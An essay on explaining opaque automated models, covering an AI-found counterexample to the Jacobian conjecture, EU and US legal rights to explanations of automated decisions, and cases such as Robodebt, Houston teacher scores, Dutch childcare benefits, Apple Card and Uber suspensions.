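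The proof that the Jacobian conjecture is false is surveyable in Tymoczko's sense, since a reader can check it quickly, but it explains almost nothing. Terence Tao writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it looks like "a massive miracle". For the map to be locally invertible, 1,299 coefficients in a calculation must all cancel out, but each of the map's three formulas has at most 120 adjustable coefficients.

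Tao wrote an explanation, building on work that others had done after the discovery. It starts from school algebra, with the multiplication of a linear expression by a quadratic one, such as (*t* − 1) by (*t* − 2)(*t* − 3). The product alone doesn't show which linear factor was used, because (*t* − 2) times (*t* − 1)(*t* − 3) gives the same cubic, as does (*t* − 3) times (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2). Multiplication is therefore three-to-one. But someone who also knows that the linear factor was close to (*t* − 1) can recover both factors, so multiplication is locally but not globally invertible. Fable's map is a disguised version of this multiplication.

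The disguise is harder to explain. The pairs of factors make up a curved space with more than three dimensions, and the counterexample works only because one slice of it can be straightened into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can verify this by calculation but says he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation". *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains less, accounting for which combinations of variables appear in the formulas but leaving the coefficients as an open problem.

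Tao's account explains why the conjecture fails, not how Fable found the map, so it is clearly an explanation of the phenomenon. It also meets de Regt's criterion fairly well, since a reader who follows it can see without calculation why there should be three inputs and not two or five. To meet Douglas's standard, it should also help people find something new. The obvious place to try is the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

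### Whether understanding is the goal

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to the way AI companies were using famous problems as benchmarks. They argue in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Tao posted on his blog, that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solution used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified until they could teach them to students. The medallists fear that producing true statements ever faster, without this discussion and simplification, could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. They do not deny that AI can help people understand mathematics.

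In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that people learn from working on problems. At about eleven, while trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, he noticed a pattern in the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125. Their differences are 7, 19, 37 and 61, the differences of those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are all 6. He never proved the theorem, but finding the pattern himself later helped him understand the mathematics of such sequences much better. He did not sign the letter because he thinks some mathematicians solve problems to gain understanding, while others, including himself, value understanding largely because it helps them solve problems.

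*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), published by Proofs and Prompts, presents replies by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, and M. Levent Doğan. Nguyen argues that what counts as understanding changes, and that mathematicians already use theorems they don't fully understand. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. Doğan accepts that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities have spent decades rewarding mathematicians for the number of papers they publish. He therefore thinks it would be strange to blame machines for becoming good at what the profession has rewarded.

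Nguyen is right that individual mathematicians rely on work they don't understand. In the past, though, they could usually assume that somebody understood each part, and they could not assume this about the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Doğan's point seems more useful, because universities can act on it. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes that they give a new and compelling "motivated explanation" about as much credit as they have given a proof of an open problem. Tao's digestion would presumably qualify as such an explanation.

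### How often explanations help

These cases show that explaining an opaque model can lead to a theorem or a class of drugs, but not how often it does. Suppose 100 teams apply attribution methods to their networks, and ten find something that later work confirms. If only those ten publish, readers will see ten successes and no failures. Davies and colleagues describe two problems on which their method worked, but these do not show how many other problems it would have failed on.

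AlphaFold's accuracy is an exception among these cases because the evidence for it was not hand-picked. CASP's organisers chose the proteins, entrants had to predict the structures before seeing the answers, and assessors counted the bad predictions along with the good ones. The discovery of Tmem81's role relied on the same program, but it is a hand-picked case.

It is also hard to know what would have happened without the explanations. Davies and colleagues might have found the same three quantities by leaving out inputs one at a time and retraining the network. Wong and colleagues' comparison of compounds with and without rationales is better evidence, though it comes from a single project. A research funder could learn more by giving attributions to a random half of the teams that use opaque models and counting the confirmed discoveries in each half a few years later.

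## Laws and rulings that require explanations

Scientists can decide how well they need to understand a model before using it, but several laws require lenders, employers and public offices to explain decisions they make with automated systems. These laws differ in how much of a decision has to be automated for them to apply, who has to explain it, and how much the person affected learns.

### The EU's data protection regulation

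The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

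Article 15 lets people find out what data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes decisions that Article 22 covers, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences.

Neither article contains the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, which lists a right to an explanation among the safeguards people should have. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital does not create a duty by itself.

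Scholars disagreed about whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation would create a right to explanation. In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that it would. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that it would not. They pointed out that legislators had considered putting the right in the binding text but had left it in the preamble. They read Article 15 as requiring only a general account of how a system works, because the same words appear in Articles 13 and 14, which mostly apply before there is any decision to explain.

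Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered, also in 2017, that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest. They also doubted that explaining a system is as different from explaining a decision as Wachter and colleagues supposed. They seem to be right about the lender's two-input formula, since an applicant who knows the formula and her own data can work out that she scored 2 and needed 5. Their point is weaker for a network with 200 inputs, because a general statement such as "we consider your payment history" wouldn't explain her refusal.

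### When a score counts as a decision

Companies often share the work of making a decision. SCHUFA, the main German credit agency, calculates a score for how likely a person is to repay, and banks decide whom to lend to. After a bank refused one applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but would not reveal how much weight it gave each input. It argued that it only informed banks, which made the decisions themselves.

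The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, rejected this argument in December 2023. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) summarises the ruling as saying that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role. The Court was worried that, without this rule, the agency would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

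The ruling leaves national courts to judge when a score is decisive. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants who score below a cutoff, the score is almost certainly decisive. This is much harder to judge if loan officers read every file and approve 45 of those 100.

### A ten-euro phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled most of the 2017 dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a mobile phone contract worth 10 euros a month. A phone company refused the contract to a customer, identified as CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically and found that she could not be relied on to pay. When she asked why, the agency sent her a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Viennese court that later heard the case, the information she received suggested that her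 credit was very good.

An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had broken Article 15. The agency sent her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that it had already done enough. CK went to court again. This time the judges appointed an expert, who said the agency should disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula
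- the value it had assigned to CK for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check these answers. The Viennese court then asked the Court of Justice what the law required.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result. The Court reasoned that the purpose of Article 15 is to let people use their rights under Article 22, and that someone who does not understand the reasons for a decision cannot properly contest it. This is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued.

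The Court also held that a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation does not alone meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A system's complexity does not excuse the organisation from explaining it. The expert's list would therefore not have been enough without an explanation in plain language.

The lender could probably meet the duty with a short letter. It could tell the refused applicant that it used only her income and her record of missed payments, that each missed payment counts against her as much as a 15,000 drop in income, and that she would have qualified with an income of 55,000. If the lender used a network with 200 inputs, it would have to decide which to describe and how to group them, with little guidance from the judgment.

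The Court suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which national judges may accept but don't have to. The Court also said that people must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used, and a single counterfactual, such as "15,000 more income", usually leaves out some of that data.

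The words "actually applied" seem to require a faithful explanation. A plausible reason that played no part in the result would not be enough, even if it could justify the refusal. However, CK may have trouble checking whether an explanation is faithful. The Court said that another part of Article 15 lets her see the data on record and check that they are correct, but it did not say that she must receive enough information to verify the logic herself. She may have to rely on a data protection authority to do that, since it can demand whatever information it needs from the company.

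### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that it could not reveal more without giving away a trade secret. Austrian law supported this argument because it generally denied people access to information if access would compromise a business secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press summary *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion.

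A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must instead give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against those of the person requesting it and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, which the expert's list of scores would have contained. The authority or court might, for example, check the list and tell CK only whether her score was consistent with it.

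This is a substantial change, because the company no longer decides whether its own secrecy is justified. But the right is still not quick or easy to use, and a company can owe an explanation for years without providing it. CK won her first case in October 2019, and she was still trying to get the explanation when the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later. Few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long.

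### New rules for credit and high-risk AI

Two newer EU laws require explanations even if a person makes the final decision. The first is the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026. According to SmarterArticles, whenever a lender's check of consumers' ability to repay *involves* automated processing of personal data, Article 18 lets them ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their point of view, ask for a person to intervene, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

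The legal scholar Łukasz Górski points out that "involves" is easier to satisfy than "based solely on". If a loan officer considers a score together with a long interview, a lender might argue that the score was not decisive and that Article 22 does not apply. Under the directive, it doesn't matter whether the score was decisive. The directive also links the explanation to a review, so an applicant who finds a wrongly recorded payment can raise it with a reviewer. But it covers only consumer credit, and each country has to write it into national law, so the details may vary.

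The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, contains a broader right to an explanation in Article 86. According to *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for the Austrian government, the European Parliament added the article late in the negotiations. Article 86 covers decisions that organisations make based on output from certain high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those for assessing credit, selecting job applicants, pricing life and health insurance, deciding on public benefits and marking students' work.

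Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when a decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way, and she believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the organisation that used the system, not the company that built it, for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so people will often have to rely on the GDPR first.

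Wendehorst and Dorffner think the SCHUFA ruling removed much of the need for Article 86, because it had already extended the GDPR to scores that strongly influence a human decision. Legislators presumably meant Article 86 to add something, so Wendehorst and Dorffner conclude that it covers any use of a system that could, by its nature, significantly influence the outcome. In their view, the exception for systems that do not materially influence decisions can depend on what the provider designed the system to do, but an employer cannot escape the duty to explain by claiming that it used a high-risk hiring system only for minor tasks.

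### Whether Article 86 already applies

Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone the main rules for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay, since the organisations writing them had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

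The postponement concerns Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, says that obligations the amendment does not address keep their original dates. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since August 2026.

Article 86 probably gives almost nobody an enforceable right in practice yet. It concerns "high-risk" systems, and the provisions that legislators postponed include Article 6(2), which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk. A possible objection is that Annex III already lists the systems, so it is clear which ones Article 86 covers.

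Article 111(2) is a further obstacle to that reply. Under the amended article, the Act applies to organisations using a high-risk system that was in service before the postponed date only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. That date is in December 2027, so any high-risk system a lender uses today was in service before it and cannot yet have been redesigned after it. On this reading, a lender that refuses an applicant in December 2026 owes her no explanation under Article 86, although it may owe her one under the GDPR and the credit directive.

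The wording of Article 111(2) favours a broad exemption for older systems, because it refers to the whole regulation. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, another law firm's summary, describes the article more narrowly, as exempting these systems from "the high-risk obligations". A court that took this view might treat Article 86 as a separate remedy that people can already use.

Under the exemption, a lender that installed a network in 2025 and never significantly changed it could stay outside Article 86 indefinitely, while a competitor that installed the same network in January 2028 would have to explain its refusals. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they have not changed significantly.

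### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether or not they use a computer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, a lender usually has to notify a refused applicant within 30 days of receiving her complete application. The lender must either give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It cannot simply say that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

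The official commentary on the regulation requires much less detail than a European court might. The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help her. A lender could therefore comply by listing "income" and "missed payments" without telling her what income she needed.

The commentary also allows a lender that uses a scoring system to choose the reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant, or furthest below applicants who only just passed. These two methods can give different answers. The refused applicant scored two points below average on income and three points below average on missed payments, so the first method ranks missed payments first. Suppose that applicants who just pass earn 55,000 on average and have missed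 two payments. Compared with them, she loses three points on income and none on missed payments, so the second method names only income. Both notices would be accurate, but they would give her different ideas about what to change.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, said that these duties apply equally to complex models. A lender may not use a model that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. The bureau added that lenders who rely on post-hoc explanations must be able to check that the explanations are accurate, which may be impossible for some models. In 2023 it said that lenders may not tick the closest reason on its sample form if the form does not list the real one.

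Such guidance states the bureau's reading of the law, and the bureau can withdraw it without changing the law, as it did with dozens of guidance documents in 2025. The Act and the regulation themselves require lenders to give specific reasons, and neither makes an exception for complicated models. But without active guidance, a lender may be less sure how accurate a post-hoc explanation has to be.

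Some states' laws cover more than credit. Colorado has passed an Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act, and on 6 October 2026 its law department issued an interim draft of the detailed rules on what organisations must disclose, how people can correct their data and how they can have a decision reconsidered. Kerry Thornhill argues in a formal comment on the draft that naming a category of data is not enough (Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises the comment). An applicant who learns that an employer considered "employment information" does not know what to look into. If she learns that the employer counted four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can check the record or question the requirement.

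Thornhill also wants reviewers to have the authority to change a decision, and wants them to record what they consider during the review. Thornhill does not claim that Colorado already requires all of this. The proposals would address a weakness of the American credit notice, which can state the reason for a refusal without giving the applicant anyone to dispute it with.

| Rule | Who must explain | Which decisions | What they must explain |
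|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The organisation that decides, or an agency whose score determines the outcome | Solely automated decisions with serious effects | The procedure and principles actually applied |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The lender | Credit checks that involve automated processing | The logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision |
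| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses the system | Decisions based on the output of listed high-risk systems, with serious effects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender | Refusals of credit, automated or not | The specific principal reasons |

### Whether technical methods can meet these duties

None of these laws specifies a technical method. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten well-known methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties to try to work out which best suit the AI Act. They used ChatGPT to generate initial ratings, then reviewed the literature and changed all of them. A legal expert on the team judged which properties each part of the Act requires.

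For Article 86 they gave equal weight to faithfulness, robustness and brevity. Robustness combines stability, which counts in full, with resistance to manipulation, which counts half. DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, scored 1 for stability because it can give different answers each time it runs, and 4 for resistance to manipulation. Its robustness is therefore (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 1.5 = 2 out of 5, or 0.40. Their ratings and formula give these results for four of the methods:

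| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP came first, and the rankings within each property stayed the same when the researchers slightly changed their ratings of how strongly the law requires each of its parts. They weighted the three properties equally and did not test other weightings. If brevity counted for half and the other two for a quarter each, Anchors would beat SHAP by 0.76 to 0.75. That weighting would be defensible, given how much the Court of Justice insisted on concise explanations when it interpreted the GDPR.

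Sovrano and colleagues say that their scores do not prove compliance. SHAP gets the top score for faithfulness only when a program calculates its values exactly, and most programs estimate them. More importantly, the scores measure how well a method describes a model, but Article 86 also requires the lender to explain what role the system played. That role depends on facts that no attribution method can supply, such as whether a loan officer read the file.

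Others are more pessimistic. According to SmarterArticles, a 2026 systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most research meant to connect explainable AI with the law fails to do so. Górski goes further and argues that technical explanations are a "regulatory fiction" that lets companies satisfy the law on paper without helping the people they have refused.

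Górski's phrase seems fair for a lender that sends a refused applicant only a list of SHAP values, which would not tell her how to qualify or whether the refusal was a mistake. But the phrase is too strong as a description of everything these laws require. Without an explanation method such as SHAP, a lender can still tell her what data it used, where the data came from, what score she needed and who can review the refusal. It needs such a method mainly to explain why a complicated model gave her that score, and it would not need one even for that if it used a readable formula instead.

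## What happened with deployed systems

Lawsuits and official inquiries have produced detailed records of a few automated systems that harmed people or were suspected of harming them. Some were secret, but one used a rule simple enough for a schoolchild to follow. In several cases, a better explanation would have solved only part of the problem.

### Houston's secret teacher scores

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly by how much their students' test results improved. SAS, a private company, compared each teacher's students with the state average and sent the district a score. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal for several years. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It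 fell far short, but 20% to 25% of them left in each of three years.

A small error in a teacher's score could change the teacher's rating. The rating depended on the score divided by its standard error, a measure of the score's uncertainty. With a standard error of 2, a teacher who scored −3.98 got −1.99 and was rated "below", while one who scored −4.02 got −2.01 and the lowest rating, "well below".

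SAS kept its method secret from both the district and the teachers, and the district did not check the scores or pay anyone else to check them. The district admitted that mistakes could happen but told teachers that it could not correct a single score because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which might change every other teacher's score. The teachers' expert had much more access to the program than the teachers did but still could not reproduce the scores.

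Nine teachers and their union sued. In May 2017 the court let them pursue their claim that the district was denying them due process, the fair procedure the US Constitution requires before a government takes away something like a secure job. This claim was about whether teachers could check the calculation of their scores. The court relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their urine samples retested. It rejected the claim that the scores were an irrational way to judge teaching, because the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools".

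The district had already given teachers a general description of the method and a list of the students counted toward their scores, and the court thought this was not enough. A fuller explanation of one teacher's score would probably not have been enough either, since the score depended on data about everyone else. The teachers needed the data and the program, or an auditor who had both. But the court did not think SAS had to reveal its secrets, and wrote that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy. The EU's highest court, by contrast, wants companies to show their secrets to a judge or regulator.

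The case ended in a settlement that October, and nobody ever established how many of the teachers' scores were wrong. According to the union's announcement, which the education historian Ravitch (2017) reprinted, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test or challenge. The American Federation of Teachers said this ended the practice in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

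### Robodebt's simple average

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, averaged a person's income evenly across the year. A seasonal worker who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and nothing in the other six would therefore appear to earn 1,000 dollars every fortnight. To simplify the real benefit rules, suppose that someone without earnings gets 500 dollars a fortnight and loses 50 cents for every dollar she earns. At 1,000 dollars a fortnight, the worker would be entitled to 500 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 0. The government would demand back all 13 payments she received while out of work, or 6,500 dollars, although she owed nothing.

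Officials had compared benefit records with tax data for years, but they investigated only about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year and could ask employers for pay records. The new system was meant to handle about 783,000 cases in 2016–17. People had to find their own payslips, some several years old, and the system used the average if they did not reply or left gaps.

In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017), Richard Glenn, then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, reported that many of those who complained had not realised that the system would average their income. Even a simple rule like averaging is opaque to people who haven't been told about it. The first letters were unclear and left out the phone number of the responsible team. People who called the general number often waited a long time to speak to staff who did not always understand the system.

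Glenn had access to the rules, and he recommended explaining the averaging more clearly. But he also concluded that the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available" to the department at the time. For the seasonal worker, this would mean only that the department had calculated correctly from the wrong income. An expert who can read a rule may still fail to stop it, especially if the investigation is mainly about communication.

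The Australian government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied on income averaging alone. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), it had wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. The court said it should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials that many people on benefits do not earn the same amount every fortnight.

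Many people complained from late 2016, and some appealed successfully. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Jonathan Beach wrote that the government had continued the scheme despite numerous tribunal decisions against averaging and legal advice that it was unlawful. An appeal could cancel one person's debt while the department kept applying the same rule to everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, recommended publishing tribunal decisions that raise important legal points and making sure senior officials see them.

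The commission also found evidence that led to a larger settlement. In June 2026 Beach approved 475 million dollars in compensation, on top of the 112 million settlement the court approved in 2021. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than 2.4 billion dollars and says that some people went without food or died by suicide because of the scheme.

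A plain explanation would have helped people who still had their payslips, since they could have replaced the average with their real earnings. A wrong input like that average gives someone strong grounds to have a decision reversed. But an explanation would not have made the scheme lawful, and the officials who had read the legal advice did not need an explanation of the rule.

### Dutch parents accused of fraud

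From 2013 the Dutch tax authorities used an algorithm to score applications for childcare benefits by how likely they were to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes it as a risk classification model. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that one of the inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and the model rated non-Dutch applicants as a higher risk.

According to the European AI & Society Fund's *How AI-driven welfare systems are deepening inequality and poverty across Europe*, Dutch authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud and suspended their benefits. Amnesty International reports that for years parents got no answer when they asked what they had done wrong. It adds that the authorities had to show that the system was efficient, which gave them an incentive to recover as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations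 were true. The affair brought down the Dutch government in January 2021.

An explanation of the model could have exposed its use of citizenship much earlier. A parent told "Your application would not have been flagged if you were Dutch" would have had strong evidence of discrimination, and could have objected without understanding the rest of the model. Anyone inside the tax authorities who could see the list of inputs could have raised the same objection without an explanation of any particular score.

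A risk score is a reason to check an application, not evidence of fraud. A parent who learned why the model had flagged her would still need officials to tell her which form or payment they thought was false. Some parents came under suspicion through investigations of whole childcare agencies, not through the model, so explaining its scores would not have helped them.

The repayment rules made matters much worse. For years the authorities demanded the whole benefit back from parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. A parent who had received 10,000 euros and could not account for 200 euros of her own contribution might have to repay all 10,000. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until 2019, so parents who understood the demand could still lose their appeals.

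### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his limit on Apple's new credit card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He said Apple's staff blamed the algorithm but could not explain the difference. Other couples reported similar differences, and New York's Department of Financial Services began to investigate Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

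The department examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. Many couples had assumed people who share their money should get the same credit limit, but the bank assessed each person separately. For example, a woman who had mostly used a card in her husband's name might have a short credit history of her own. The bank could identify the reasons, such as debts or missed payments, for each decision that people had complained about. The department criticised the bank for poor transparency and customer service, which had reduced people's trust in its decisions.

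Better explanations would probably have helped most here, because the bank had lawful reasons and only needed to tell people what they were. But an explanation such as "your credit history is short" would not have shown Hansson's wife that the bank treated women lawfully in general. The department needed data on thousands of applicants to show that. The finding does not settle whether it is fair to judge spouses by separate credit histories, which may reflect whose name couples used to put on their accounts.

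### Uber's automatic suspensions

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically and telling drivers too little about it. The case began when a human rights group took complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case concerns events between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since stopped the violations.

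Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers it flagged for possible fraud, such as apparent detours to raise the fare. The authority says the software also suspended drivers with low customer ratings, sometimes permanently.

The authority found two separate violations. Uber had let software alone make decisions with serious effects, which Article 22 of the GDPR generally forbids, and it had not properly informed drivers that this was happening. Correcting one violation would not have corrected the other, and a driver needs both an explanation of the decision and a person who answers for it. Suppose the software suspends a driver for a detour she took because police had closed a road. If Uber tells her the reason but nobody reviews the case, she has nobody to tell about the closed road. If an employee reviews the case but Uber tells her nothing, the employee may never hear about the closure.

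The published summary does not divide the fine among the violations, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, mentions a 2023 fine of 10 million euros for failing to inform drivers. The much larger fine in 2026 may mean that the Dutch regulator considered the lack of human review more serious, but the two cases probably differed in other ways too.

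Uber has appealed, and no court has made a final decision. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company calls the fine disproportionate and says its policies include human review and let drivers dispute suspensions. Uber says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and denies that it ever automated permanent deactivation. It also says that in 2021 it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe because of low ratings. That number covers a single year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, so it doesn't show how many drivers lost income. The fine doesn't measure their losses either, because the authority calculated it as a fraction of Uber's turnover.

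### What openness would have fixed

One way to compare these cases is to imagine that each institution had been completely open about its system from the start but changed nothing else.

| Case | What openness would probably have fixed | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| Houston | Teachers' inability to check their scores | The dispute over whether test results measure good teaching |
| Robodebt | Some false debts, where people had kept payslips | An unlawful rule that officials went on using after losing appeals |
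| Dutch childcare benefits | The use of citizenship, if someone had challenged it | Excessive repayments and hostile investigations |
| Apple Card | Much of the suspicion | Low limits for people with short credit histories |
| Uber | Drivers' ignorance of how the suspensions worked | Suspensions that nobody reviewed |

Opacity was the main problem only in Houston and, in a milder form, with the Apple Card. Robodebt failed mainly because a bad rule replaced people's real earnings with wrong data. The Dutch affair combined opacity with discrimination, harsh rules and ineffective appeals. In Uber's case, the lack of human review seems at least as important as the lack of information.

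The opacity in these three cases came mostly from secrecy or poor communication. SAS would not reveal its method, the Australian government did not explain the averaging in its letters, and the bank behind the Apple Card did not pass on reasons it had. Post-hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP are meant to explain models too complex for anyone to follow, so they would have made little difference. They could matter more as more institutions use large neural networks for such decisions.

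### Failures that leave no record

Scandals are a biased sample of automated decisions, because systems that work well rarely attract an inquiry, and neither do systems whose mistakes nobody notices. Scandal counts also don't show how often each type of system fails. If 20 of 2,000 secret systems and 5 of 100 readable ones caused scandals, the secret systems would have caused more scandals but at a lower rate, 1% compared with 5%. For the kinds of system described here, nobody knows how many of each are in use.

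Secrecy can make systems look better or worse than they are. It may hide mistakes, as it could have done in Houston, where nobody could check the scores, or attract investigations of systems that turn out to be lawful, as with the Apple Card.

The record also depends on who complains. The Houston teachers had a union with more than 6,100 members, the French drivers had a human rights group, and Hansson had a large following on Twitter. A law firm took on the Robodebt case on a no-win, no-fee basis. The Federal Court of Australia thought the case would probably not have gone ahead otherwise, although it concerned hundreds of thousands of people. Someone with a small false debt and no such support might just pay it, and no court would hear about it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Australia consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated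 decisions. Such a body could examine systems that nobody has complained about.
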